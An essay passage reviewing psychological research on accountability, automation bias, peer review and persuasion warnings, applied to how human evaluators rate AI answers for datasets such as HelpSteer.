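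That is a fair point about the students, but developers still have a problem, because an evaluator reading an AI's answer can make the same assumption about its eleven references, its list of caveats and its paragraph on the history of the problem. If she expects to defend her verdict, she has a reason to find some use for them, and the error in the third line of the calculation becomes one consideration among many.

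### Avoiding the decision or leaving it to others

People who must answer for a judgment can also avoid making it. In *Coping With Accountability Cross-Pressures*, Green, Visser and Tetlock (2000) studied people who had to answer to audiences that disagreed with each other, and varied the strength of the arguments these people faced. Someone who answers to two such audiences can't please both by agreeing with them. She can work hard to find a compromise that takes both sides seriously, or she can evade the choice by putting it off or passing it to someone else.

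An evaluator can easily avoid a choice by calling two answers equally good, giving both a middling grade, or skipping the question. A company that introduces accountability should count ties and skips as well as errors. Otherwise its evaluators could appear to improve because they have stopped judging the hard cases. Removing the "equally good" button forces a choice, but some people may then choose at random.

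People can also put less effort into evaluating something when they know that others are judging it too. Petty, Harkins and Williams (1980) tested this in *The Effects of Group Diffusion of Cognitive Effort on Attitudes* by asking students to evaluate an editorial in favour of the comprehensive exam. They told some students that they were the only evaluator and others that they were one of ten. The arguments varied in strength. Students who believed they were solely responsible thought more about the arguments, and rated strong ones higher and weak ones lower, than students who believed they shared the job. By the standard test, sharing the evaluation reduced scrutiny. Psychologists use the term social loafing for this tendency to make less effort in a group.

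The finding matters for a common way of improving human ratings, which is to collect several for each answer and take the majority verdict. An invented example shows how the benefit can disappear. Suppose an evaluator catches a certain kind of error 70% of the time when she works alone, but only 60% of the time when she knows others are checking too. If evaluators make their mistakes independently, a majority vote of three catches the error about 65% of the time, a vote of five about 68%, and a vote of seven about 71%. The company therefore needs seven evaluators to do slightly better than one working alone.

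The example favors majority voting because it assumes that most people still catch the error. If the wrong answer is persuasive enough that each evaluator catches it only 45% of the time, a majority of three catches it about 43% of the time, and larger groups do even worse. Evaluators in a group can still feel responsible if each expects to explain her own verdict, whatever the others decide.

### When accountability helps

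Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this research to find out when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. They argue that this depends partly on the cause of the error. Accountability should help if people go wrong because they aren't paying attention and could do better by looking harder at the information they have, like the jurors who relied on first impressions. It should make no difference if people lack special training that the problem requires, as with the question about breast cancer screening.

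Accountability should do harm when people use information that they ought to ignore but that doesn't look irrelevant, as happened with Robert's tennis. It should also do harm when the wrong choice is the easiest to justify. Tetlock and Mellers note that accountability can make people take evidence against their own view more seriously, but they also cite research in which it left people more open to "superficially plausible but specious reasoning". A persuasive wrong answer from an AI system fits that description well. It comes with reasons that an evaluator can repeat when she has to explain her verdict. If the right answer is short and plain, she will have to work out a justification herself.

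The wider literature looks more encouraging than Tetlock's remark to Beck. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a review of 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016, found many desirable effects on people's decisions and behaviour. But the most common effect is that people take more time, and the students with the tennis player show how they can spend extra effort badly. Most of the experiments used students in laboratories, and accountability affected students more than professionals.

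Lerner and Tetlock conclude that people are most likely to think carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming any opinion, that they will have to answer for their judgment to someone whose views they don't know. That person should also want an accurate judgment, care more about how people reached it than about which verdict they gave, be reasonably well informed, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

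The experiments on timing and on known audiences directly support the conditions that evaluators get early notice and don't know the reviewer's views. The other conditions seem sensible, and it is easy to see how accountability would fail without them. An evaluator who thinks her reviewer only wants the paperwork finished will do no more than fill it in. One who regards the questions as snooping may focus on protecting herself. When the answers under review are persuasive and come from an AI, the most important condition may be that the reviewer knows the subject. If the reviewer understands it no better than the evaluator does, the evaluator can pass on the AI's explanation, and the reviewer will find it as convincing as she did.

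## Accountability in working settings

Tetlock's jurors each gave one verdict, but an evaluator may rate AI answers for months. The company can ask her to explain how she reached her verdicts (process accountability) or score her on whether they were right (outcome accountability).

### Marking the working or the answer

Researchers on judgment have mostly favoured process accountability, in which people answer for their method and so can at least adopt a good one. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) review the reasons for this preference in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*. In one experiment they cite, by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), outcome accountability reduced complex thinking when people judged the attitudes of others. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which may give him another reason to hit the ball but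 doesn't tell him how. In other experiments, people who answered for results became more committed to plans they had already put money into.

The advantage depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people combined several pieces of information into one judgment. Process accountability produced better judgments than outcome accountability in relatively simple tasks, but not in more complex ones where the pieces matter in combination. Checking a shopping list against a recipe is simple in this sense because a missing egg is an error whatever else is on the list, while checking a drug dose is complex because the same 500 milligrams may suit one patient and harm another with kidney disease. Another paper states its result in its title, *Justifying the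 judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*.

People may also disagree about what a good method is. In advertising agencies, research staff tend to favour numbers, while creative staff favour empathy and personal judgment. According to *Do the Right Thing*, asking both to justify themselves can make each side favour its own way of deciding, making agreement harder. A company that hires programmers and novelists to rate the same answers could have the same problem.

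### Ten months of forecasting

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, which left people no time to learn from their results. Chang and colleagues ran theirs from August 2014 to June 2015. Their 1,850 participants estimated probabilities for up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. Everyone in the main comparison took the same 90-minute forecasting course, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of accountability.

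Outcome-accountable forecasters received scores for accuracy alone, about three times a month on average. Process-accountable forecasters received a monthly score for how they worked. Half of that score was based on behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful each person's written reasons were and how well they applied what the course taught. In the hybrid condition, accuracy and process counted equally.

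The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a person gave and what happened. Someone who gives an event a 75% chance scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125 if it happens. Zero is perfect, and always saying 50% on a question with two outcomes scores 0.5. The third column of the table shows what probability a forecaster would have to assign to the true outcome every time to earn each score.

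| Accountable for | Brier score of the group's averaged forecasts | Equivalent probability | Readings of a comment that changed the reader's forecast | Retention, working alone / in teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 63% | 8.2% | 86% / 85% |
| Both | 0.297 | 61% | 9.9% | 82% / 80% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% | 10.6% | 78% / 81% |

Outcome accountability produced slightly better forecasts than process accountability. The difference was even smaller among individual forecasters than in the group averages. Individuals accountable for process had worse Brier scores than those accountable for outcomes, but the difference was barely reliable, and it disappeared on a simpler measure of accuracy. The two groups did equally well on questions from early in the tournament, and the advantage of outcome accountability appeared on later questions, after people had seen many of their forecasts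 succeed or fail.

In all three groups, people who reported using the course's guidelines more often also forecast more accurately, yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use them, did worst. Gaming probably doesn't explain this, because forecasters never learned exactly which behaviours counted. Chang and colleagues suggest that people who answer for their process watch themselves too closely and stick to standard practice when they should try something else. The process group also received scores less often. The researchers admit that better guidelines, or more detailed feedback on how people applied them, might have changed the result.

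The apparent benefit of having any accountability was much larger in a separate comparison, but the groups also differed in training and feedback. Forecasters with no accountability, training or feedback scored 0.411, against 0.282 for a similar group accountable for outcomes. The lack of training probably matters little, since outcome-accountable forecasters without training scored 0.269. The lack of feedback could matter a great deal, because people who never learn that they were wrong have little chance to improve.

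One clear benefit of process accountability was that people wrote reasons that convinced more readers. This was useful in the tournament because 85% of the changes readers made to their forecasts improved accuracy. However, a change prompted by a process-accountable writer improved accuracy no more than a change prompted by anyone else.

Chang and colleagues think outcome accountability did well because the forecasters faced many questions with clear answers and learned those answers soon enough to adjust. They expect process accountability to do better where standard practice reliably produces good results, or where people mainly need to coordinate. Either kind could work better for rating AI answers, depending on how soon evaluators can learn that they were wrong.

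### Following a machine's advice

People who work with automated systems often follow a machine's advice without checking it, or miss a problem because the machine didn't report it. Psychologists call this automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students carried out a simplified flying task. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their instruments were always right.

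The aid gave no instruction on six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of these on average, compared with 0.2 among students who had never had one. On another six, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.9 times on average. Nearly a quarter followed all six bad instructions. Students followed the aid this often even though they underestimated its accuracy, putting it at 82% when it was 94%. They still gave more correct responses overall with the aid (89) than without it (84).

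A 2023 medical study described in BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* had similarly mixed results. AI help raised 40 clinicians' accuracy at reading knee scans from 87.2% to 96.4%, but the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) still offers accountability as a remedy, and contrasts it with knowing more about AI, which doesn't reliably help. In one study of medical decision software, people with moderate knowledge of AI over-relied on the software more often than novices or experts did.

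The result has been less consistent among professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline-style scenarios to pilots who flew highly automated aircraft, and imposing accountability on them made no significant difference. Analyzing the data afterwards, the researchers found that pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This doesn't establish that feeling accountable made them more careful, since careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots are already responsible for their aircraft at work, so being asked to justify a simulated flight may not have added much.

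*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a simulated combat task in which 52 students identified targets with the help of an aid. They made more errors when the aid was right 60% of the time than when it was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. In the hiring research that BrainFacts describes, reminding people that the final decision was theirs did not help, but showing them ratings of each candidate on several factors instead of a single score from zero to five did. A reminder of responsibility is weaker than real accountability because it doesn't tell people that anyone will question them about their decision.

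The flying task suits accountability unusually well because students could catch a bad instruction by looking at an always-correct gauge on the same screen, so they needed only a reason to look. The aid also gave no argument for its instructions. A chatbot, by contrast, will explain at length why its answer is right, and the person evaluating the answer has no such gauge. The flying experiments are therefore evidence mainly that accountability helps people catch errors anyone would see on checking, such as a citation to a page that doesn't exist.

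### Reviewers who sign their names

Reviewing a paper for a scientific journal is closer to rating an AI's answer than flying is, because the reviewer must judge a long argument without an answer key. Reviewers have traditionally been anonymous to authors, and the medical journal *BMJ* ran a series of trials to see what would happen if they weren't.

In *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations*, van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999) sent each of 125 papers to two reviewers and asked one, chosen at random, to let the authors know their name. Editors who didn't know which reviewers were identified scored the reviews from 1 to 5. Identified reviewers averaged 3.09 and anonymous ones 3.06, and both groups spent about the same time on their reviews. But 35% of the reviewers asked to reveal their names declined to review, compared with 23% of the others,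 a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010) tested a stronger form of accountability in *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted*. All the reviewers signed their reviews, and half were told that theirs might also appear on the journal's website. This half spent 182 minutes on the review, 25 minutes longer than the others, but neither editors nor authors saw any improvement. Of the 1,039 people the journal approached, 55% declined, though the researchers had no ordinary refusal rate to compare this with. Because the invitation described the study, people who disliked the idea of publication could decline before the trial began. The researchers suggest that those who remained may have been the more careful reviewers, with less room to improve.

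The scale in these trials measured whether a reviewer did things such as discuss the methods and back up her comments, but not whether she was right. Van Rooyen and colleagues point out that a review can score well and still contain mistaken comments. A 1998 trial they cite is more useful for AI feedback. In that trial, 221 reviewers commented on the same paper, which contained deliberate errors, and the reviewers whose names the authors would learn were no better at finding them.

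In *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016) combined the trials and found that reviews were slightly better, by 0.14 standard deviations, when reviewers expected to lose their anonymity. One of the more favourable trials took place at the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, where signed reviews scored 5.5% higher and 76% of reviewers agreed to sign, according to *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers*.

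Bruce and colleagues also found that reviewers who expected to lose their anonymity had 44% lower odds of recommending rejection, although results varied a lot between trials. If anonymous reviewers rejected half the papers, these reviewers would reject about 36%. This is what one would expect of people who answer to an audience whose wishes they know, since every author wants their paper accepted. The reviewers seem to have become more lenient, and those in the trial with deliberate errors showed no sign of becoming more discerning.

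Authors were also poor judges of reviews. In the 1999 trial, they rated reviews that recommended publication 3.20 on average and those that recommended rejection 2.65, even though they did not yet know the journal's decision. Editors scored the two kinds almost equally. If the team that built an AI model also grades the people who evaluate it, the evaluators have a reason to judge the model favorably.

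Bringing in someone with the right knowledge seems to have helped more. Adding a statistician to the reviewers improved the finished paper by 0.58 standard deviations. This figure comes from only two trials, both at the same Spanish journal. It measures the quality of papers, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 0.14 for reviews. But the result fits the evidence on pay, which also helped little when people couldn't see what was wrong.

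### Test questions and agreement scores

Golden questions, the hidden test items whose answers a company already knows, are a form of outcome accountability, as is scoring an evaluator by how often she agrees with other evaluators. Both resemble the arrangement that worked best in the forecasting tournament, except that forecasters were scored against events. Nobody could improve his score on the North Korean missile by working out what the researchers hoped would happen. But somebody chose the answer to each golden question, and an agreement score depends on what other people think. In both cases the evaluator is accountable to an audience whose views she can guess, and guessing them may be the easiest way to do well.

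How much this matters depends on the question. Whether a program crashes on a certain input is a fact, so an evaluator does best by finding out. Judging which of two condolence letters is more helpful is partly a matter of taste, so she may do best by learning the taste of whoever wrote the answer key. If that person likes long answers with many caveats, she may begin to prefer such answers in her ordinary work too, even when they are wrong.

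A company could measure how strongly its evaluators respond to such hints by borrowing a design from research on job appraisals. In *The social context of accountability*, 191 women rated another person's performance. Some expected feedback on how they justified their ratings, and others expected a reward based on how close their ratings came to true performance scores. Half were also told that a supervisor had rated the person badly. The company could have its evaluators rate answers with known errors, which would replace the true scores, and tell half of them that management is proud of the new model.

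The tournament also suggests that evaluators need to see their mistakes. Forecasters learned the outcome of each question, but the benefit of outcome accountability still took months to appear. An evaluator who hears only that she got 84% of last month's hidden questions right can't tell which verdicts were wrong. Showing her the questions she missed would teach her more, but the company would then have to write replacements because she would recognise them.

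Researchers can also select for agreement after the evaluators have finished. The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes datasets of human judgments called HelpSteer, which other developers can use to train reward models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 people. Three to five people rate each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The researchers then keep the three ratings that agree most, and drop the pair if even those three differ by more than two points.

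This is a sensible way to remove careless ratings, but it can also remove careful ones. Suppose the first answer in a pair is wrong but persuasive. Three people rate the pair −2, −2 and −1. Two others find the error and rate it 2 and 3. The filter keeps the first three ratings, which average −1.67 and round to −2, so the dataset records the wrong answer as better. The final label doesn't show that two of the five raters strongly disagreed. A company that wants to catch persuasive errors might do better to send pairs with this much disagreement to a specialist.

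After filtering, agreement among the HelpSteer3 ratings was 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the filtering, so the score is a poor guide to how often evaluators agreed before it. Agreement also would not prove that the evaluators were right.

### Written reasons

HelpSteer's evaluators also have to explain their judgments, which is process accountability if anyone reads the explanations. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, they write 50 to 250 words on how helpful each answer is and 10 to 50 words on why one is better than the other. They may search the web to check facts.

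It isn't clear that writing reasons improved their judgments, because everyone had to do it and there was no comparison group. Wang and colleagues attribute the high agreement to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering, and don't list the written reasons as a cause.

An experiment with the earlier dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), tested whether people's written reasons are useful for training an AI judge. A judge that learned only from which answer people chose did better than one that also learned from their reasons. Among the judges that learned from reasons, those given more than one for the same pair scored 88.1% on a standard test, compared with 86.1% for those given only one. So the reasons contained some useful information, but less than one might hope. These results do not show whether having to write reasons made the evaluators choose more carefully.

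The guidelines list the ratings before the reasons, which may lead evaluators to defend scores they have already given. Evaluators may also misremember what they did. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions tended to remember expected cues that had not actually appeared. Similarly, an evaluator who usually opens the sources an answer cites may sincerely write that she opened them when she did not.

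Even if an evaluator wrote her reasons first, someone would still have to grade them. In the forecasting tournament, people who were accountable for their process became better at convincing readers, but the advice that convinced readers was no better. A reviewer who gives high marks to convincing explanations could therefore reward the evaluators who write best, whether or not they catch the most errors.

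Chatbots make this problem worse because they can produce thirty plausible words in favour of either answer almost instantly. The HelpSteer3 guidelines forbid evaluators to copy AI-written text, and the two contractors who managed the evaluators took measures to stop them using AI. An evaluator who picks an answer on a hunch and has a chatbot defend it skips the thinking that giving reasons was meant to prompt. If she consults the chatbot before choosing, she may adopt its choice, and the company will record an AI's preference as a human one. This can bias the data toward certain models' answers. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, tended to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it.

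A company can make evaluators' reasons harder to fake by asking for evidence a reviewer can check, such as the input that makes a program crash or the page of a report that contradicts the answer. An evaluator could still get a chatbot to find this evidence, but the reviewer can run the program or open the report to check whether the error is real, no matter who found it. This works less well when the evaluator thinks the answer is right, because she has no error to point to. She can say what she checked, and a reviewer who knows the subject can ask her about it in person, as the Dutch legal professionals expected their colleagues to do.

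## Warning people that a message is meant to persuade

Warning evaluators is much easier than paying them for accuracy or reviewing their reasons, because it takes only a sentence or two before they start to read. Psychologists have tested such warnings since around 1960. A warning can make people agree either more or less with the message, depending partly on whether the researcher asks for their opinion before or after they receive it.

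A warning of intent tells people that a speaker wants to change their minds. A warning of topic and position tells them what the speaker will argue for. Quinn and Wood, in their chapter of Knowles and Linn's *Resistance and Persuasion* (2004), give examples of both from a 1975 experiment by Hass and Grady. Some participants learned that they would hear a tape "designed to change your mind", and others that the tape would call for raising the New York subway fare to 50 cents.

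A commuter who knows that the speaker wants a higher fare can think of objections before the tape starts. If she knows only that he wants to change her mind, she can be wary, but she has nothing to object to until he begins. In many experiments, people were told both the speaker's position and that he meant to persuade them.

### Counterarguments, freedom and self-image

One explanation is that warnings lead people to argue against the message in their minds. The commuter goes over her reasons for opposing a higher fare and then listens for faults in the speaker's case. This takes effort, so it should happen mostly when she cares about the fare and has the time and attention to think about it. Valli and Nai (2022) note that studies have found counterarguing to be most effective under these conditions, though people also have other ways of resisting a message.

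Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance explains resistance in a way that requires much less thought from the listener. Brehm proposed that people dislike losing the freedom to decide for themselves and try to get it back. A teenager, for example, may want to see a film more because her parents have forbidden it. Similarly, someone who hears that a speaker means to change her mind may reject his message just to show that she can, without considering his arguments about subway fares at all. If so, warnings of intent should produce the most resistance.

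McGuire and Millman (1965) predicted that warnings can increase agreement. A person who expects to lose an argument may worry about looking gullible to herself. If she moves towards the speaker's position before he speaks, she can tell herself later that he didn't persuade her. This shift should happen mainly when the speaker seems hard to resist.

Cialdini and colleagues suggested in 1973 that such people move to the middle of the scale to look reasonable to whoever they have to talk to next, not because they agree with the speaker. In most experiments the speaker opposes the participants' existing view, so moving towards his position also means moving towards the middle, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

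### Warnings on issues that matter to people

Petty and Cacioppo looked for the counterarguments directly in two experiments published in 1977. They told students the topic and position of a coming message and had them list their thoughts before it began. In the first experiment, the message proposed the comprehensive exam, and students were already writing down thoughts against it and in support of their own view.

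Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, later compared these students' final opinions with those of students who had received no warning and no message. The warned students agreed with the speaker less, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in each experiment (d = −0.74 and −0.75), so the procedure as a whole had moved them away from the speaker's position. Because the procedure combined a warning, a thought-listing task and a message, this comparison can't show how much effect the warning had by itself.

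The 1979 experiment isolated the warning's effect better, because the comparison group heard the same message without a warning. This time Petty and Cacioppo used a warning of intent and varied whether a proposed university policy would take effect soon or in the distant future. The warning reduced agreement sharply among students whom the policy might affect (d = −1.32) and hardly at all among the others (d = −0.17). If opinions follow a normal curve, about nine in ten unwarned students in the first group agreed more than the average warned student in that group.

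The larger figure comes from only 20 warned and 21 unwarned students, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.99 to −0.64. That interval still doesn't overlap with the one for the less relevant policy (−0.63 to 0.28). The students didn't know in advance what the speaker would argue for, so they can't have prepared specific objections. If counterarguing caused the resistance, they must have counterargued while listening or afterwards.

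However, the experiment doesn't rule out reactance. People may care more about their freedom to decide when an issue affects them, and if so, both theories predict a larger effect for the personally relevant policy.

The result also complicates the earlier evidence on personal relevance. By itself, relevance tended to make people agree more with strong arguments and less with weak ones. When people are also warned, the same motivation can apparently lead them to argue against the speaker. An evaluator who has a bonus at stake and has just been told that an answer may be meant to persuade her could read it very closely, but with the aim of finding fault.

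### Before the message and after it

Wood and Quinn searched for every experiment in which researchers warned people of a message against their views. They analysed studies that measured opinions before the message separately from studies that measured them afterwards. In the table, a positive d means that warned people were closer to the speaker's position than the comparison group was.

| When researchers asked | Comparison group | Studies | d |
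|---|---|---|---|
| Before the message | No warning | 20 | 0.37 |
| After the message | Same message, no warning | 17 | −0.38 |
| After the message | No message, no warning | 7 | 0.21 |

While warned people were waiting for the message, their opinions moved towards the speaker's. After hearing it, they agreed with him less than they would have done without a warning. The last row shows that they still ended up somewhat closer to his position than people who had heard nothing, so the warning didn't completely prevent persuasion.

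The early agreement was strongest when the speaker was an expert (d = 0.71) and absent when the speaker was a fellow student or other peer (d = −0.04), though only three studies used peers. It was also stronger when people heard that the message had persuaded previous audiences. Both findings fit the idea that people shift their position in advance when they expect to be persuaded. But the experiments with experts also tended to use factual questions, describe the message as persuasive and deliver the warning in person, so the speaker's expertise may explain only part of the difference.

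The evidence supported Cialdini's explanation less well. If people were moving to the middle to look reasonable, they should have done so even when they knew only the topic, but three studies that tested this found little movement (d = 0.11). They should also have moved more when they expected to discuss the issue with someone than when they expected to fill in a private questionnaire, but on the whole they moved less. His explanation may still hold when people expect an immediate discussion with an opponent on an issue that doesn't affect them. In two experiments, people in that situation moved a long way towards the opponent's view (d = 0.87).

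People might also shift towards an expert simply because the expert disagrees with them. If a professor of medicine disagrees with me about X-rays, I can suspect that I may well be wrong before I hear his arguments. Wood and Quinn reply that the shift mostly vanished when the researchers cancelled the message (d = 0.08 across seven studies), even though the expert's opinion was still as good a clue. Two experiments also found no significant change among people who knew about a message but didn't expect to hear it.

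This reply is good but incomplete. In two experiments by Hass and Mann, both with expert speakers, about half of the shift remained after the cancellation (0.49 out of 1.01, and 0.57 out of 1.16). The groups were small enough that the remaining shift could be due to chance, or some people may have taken the expert's word.

Wood and Quinn explain the reversal as two responses to the same threat. People who have little reason to think about the issue protect their self-image by agreeing before the message arrives. Once people receive the message, wariness from the warning leads them to find fault with its arguments.

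However, the results from before and after the message come almost entirely from different experiments. Only two studies measured both, and neither found early agreement followed by later resistance. McGuire and Millman's participants moved slightly towards the speaker's position before the message (d = 0.24), but afterwards warned and unwarned people agreed with him equally. In Hollander's 1974 study of attitudes to joining the Peace Corps, the warning did almost nothing beforehand (d = 0.07) and seemed to increase agreement afterwards (d = 0.32). Both studies used issues that mattered little to the participants, so perhaps nobody should have expected strong resistance. Few of the researchers in the collection measured what their participants were trying to protect, and Wood and Quinn admit that they had to infer people's motives from their opinions.

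Evaluators give their verdicts after reading an answer, so the results measured after the message are the most directly relevant to their work.

### How thinking about the issue changes the effect

Arguing against a message takes thought, so people should resist it more when something makes them think about the issue and less when something stops them from doing so. Wood and Quinn's figures, with the number of studies in brackets, mostly fit this prediction.

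| Condition | Before the message | After the message |
|---|---|---|
| All studies in the main analysis | 0.37 (20) | −0.38 (17) |
| Issue affects people soon | −0.31 (3) | −0.92 (6) |
| Issue affects them less | 0.07 (3) | −0.01 (6) |
| People listed thoughts after the warning | −0.02 (4) | −0.64 (3) |
| A task distracted people after the warning | 0.60 (2) | 0.20 (3) |

The rows on relevance are the most convincing, because each of those studies compared a more relevant issue with a less relevant one. However, their results vary widely around the average of −0.92. Chen and colleagues (1992) found very large effects on relevant issues in two experiments (d = −2.31 and −2.70). Apsler and Sears found that a warning had little effect on students whom the new regulations would reach (d = −0.17) but made those who would have left by then much more favourable (d = 1.13). Dean, Austin and Watts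 (1971) found the opposite pattern. Their warning had more effect on responses to a message about annual X-rays for tuberculosis than to one about the election of a disliked politician, which they had expected people to care about more.

Distraction affected the two responses differently. When people had to do an unrelated task between the warning and the message, their resistance disappeared, as expected if they had needed that time to prepare. Early agreement remained even when people were distracted, which suggests that people can give way to an expert without thinking much about the issue. These rows are based on two or three studies each, and the two experiments by Chen and colleagues supply most of the evidence on resistance.

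In three experiments on issues that mattered to the participants, a delay of two to ten minutes between the warning and the message produced more resistance than no delay (an extra −0.34), but a delay didn't increase resistance in general. Apparently people use the time to prepare their arguments if they care about the issue and think about something else if they don't.

The evidence gives reactance little support. After the message, warnings of intent alone reduced agreement by about as much as warnings of topic and position (−0.45 and −0.42), although people learn that someone will try to change their minds only from warnings of intent. Before the message, people who learned of the speaker's intent as well as his position agreed with him more than people who learned only his position. Wood and Quinn don't dismiss the theory altogether, because it is unclear whether the original experiments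 ever made people feel that their freedom was at risk. One exception is a 1986 study by Fukada, in which warned participants reported more concern about manipulation, at least before the message.

### Resistance without better judgment

None of this shows whether a warning helps people judge arguments. In the introduction to their book, Knowles and Linn describe several sides of resistance, two of which would affect an evaluator very differently. One is distrust, a general wariness about the other person's motives. The other is scrutiny, in which people examine each point more carefully, accept the strong ones and reject the weak ones. Distrust would lower agreement with both strong and weak arguments, while scrutiny would widen the gap between them.

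Wood and Quinn classified the strength of the arguments in the studies that measured opinions after the message, and found no significant relation between argument strength and the effect of the warning.

That result is mildly discouraging, but it is far from proving that warnings lower agreement with good and bad arguments equally. The comparison was between studies, so experiments with strong arguments might also have differed from those with weak ones in topic, speaker and how much the issue mattered. With 17 studies at most, such differences could easily hide a real effect of argument strength. Wood and Quinn mention the result in a footnote, without estimating its size. A proper test would vary both the warning and the strength of the arguments within one experiment, as the studies of personal relevance did with relevance and argument strength.

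These studies may also not apply to AI feedback because every message in the main analyses attacked an opinion that people already held, so warned participants had something to defend. An evaluator comparing two explanations of a tax rule may have no opinion to defend. Four studies warned people of a message that agreed with them but went further, and found no significant effect before people received the message. This research doesn't show how people respond to a warning when they start with no opinion.

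An evaluator without a view could still overcorrect. Quinn and Wood's chapter describes research in which people who learned that something might be biasing them, such as an attractive speaker, shifted their opinions in the opposite direction. How far people shift depends on how strong they think the bias is. If an evaluator barely noticed an answer's confident tone, but a warning convinces her that it must have swayed her, she may mark down a good answer to compensate.

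Warnings about particular messages can backfire too. Some American television news programmes have run "adwatches", which examine political advertisements and put labels such as "misleading" on the screen. In some tests adwatches made viewers more sceptical of the advertisement, but in others viewers remembered more of its arguments and liked the candidate better. Quinn and Wood think the second result is likely when a programme repeats the advertisement's claims without doing much to refute them, or suggests that most of them are true.

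Sagarin and Cialdini trained people to resist illegitimate sources and found that they also became more open to legitimate ones, which is the most hopeful result in the book. The training gave people a way to tell the two kinds of source apart, which a bare warning of intent doesn't do. However, the training was about sources, and an evaluator may have to find the mistake in an answer from a system that is usually reliable.

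### Learning to spot false news

Misinformation researchers have addressed the same problem more directly, because they can measure how often people believe both true and false items. When Clayton and colleagues (2020) gave people a general warning about misleading information on social media, belief in both true and false headlines fell.

Other researchers have tried training people instead of warning them. They start from McGuire's 1964 inoculation theory, in which a weakened form of an argument prepares people to resist the full version, as a vaccine prepares the body for a virus. In the online game Bad News, which takes about 15 minutes, players run a fake news operation and try to win followers without losing credibility. They use six techniques, including impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. Go Viral! is a similar five-minute game about COVID-19. Early studies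 found that players rated false items as less reliable after playing, and concluded that the games worked.

In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed data from five of these papers. They objected that players who have become suspicious of everything will also rate false items as less reliable.

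The reanalysis measured players' ability to tell true items from false ones (sensitivity) separately from their general readiness to believe items of either kind (the criterion). Players had rated each item from 1 to 7. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham first counted only items rated 7 as "believed", then those rated 6 or more, and so on down the scale. Each cut-off gives a share of true items believed and a share of false items believed, and plotting one share against the other produces a curve. The area under the curve equals the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for someone who is guessing and 1 for someone who rates every true item above every false one. Unlike d′, this measure doesn't assume normal distributions.

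One experiment with the game Bad News shows the typical result. Among 96 players, the ability to tell true items from false ones, measured by the area under the ROC curve, rose only from 0.73 to 0.75, which could easily be chance. Their tendency to call items false rose from 0.07 to 0.24 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Neither measure changed reliably in the comparison group.

The next table combines all the experiments. It shows the change from before the game to after it, in standard deviations, for eight groups that played one of the games and five that played Tetris or nothing.

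| Measure | Bad News or Go Viral! | Tetris or nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to tell true from false | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Tendency to call items false | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

The difference in the last row was statistically reliable, but the difference in the row above it was not. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games mostly make people more inclined to call any item false. They consider this a drawback, since rejecting sound evidence about vaccines can do more harm than believing that 5G towers cause COVID-19.

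Their title claims a little too much. The figures behind the difference of 0.08 imply a 95% range from roughly −0.2 to 0.4, so the games might have improved people's ability by a useful amount without the reanalysis detecting it. The largest study, with 13,564 players, did find a small improvement (from 0.88 to 0.91). Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute this to its test items, because the two true ones were so obviously true that growing suspicion could hardly change how people judged them, while the three false ones were more ambiguous. Their explanation is reasonable, but they offered it after seeing the result, and that study had no comparison group to settle the matter.

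Four teams of researchers then repeated one of the Bad News experiments with more true posts. In all four replications, the game reduced belief in false posts and true posts by the same or nearly the same amount. In exploratory analyses, the researchers also found that players became more suspicious but no better at telling true posts from false ones.

The main reply is *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation* (2026), which applies the same kind of analysis to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It finds that both games and short videos help people tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall. One of its authors, Sander van der Linden, also co-wrote the study with 13,564 players, so an equally broad analysis by people outside the dispute would be welcome. But the meta-analysis draws on far more evidence than the 2023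 reanalysis, and its results make it hard to maintain that such training only makes people more suspicious.

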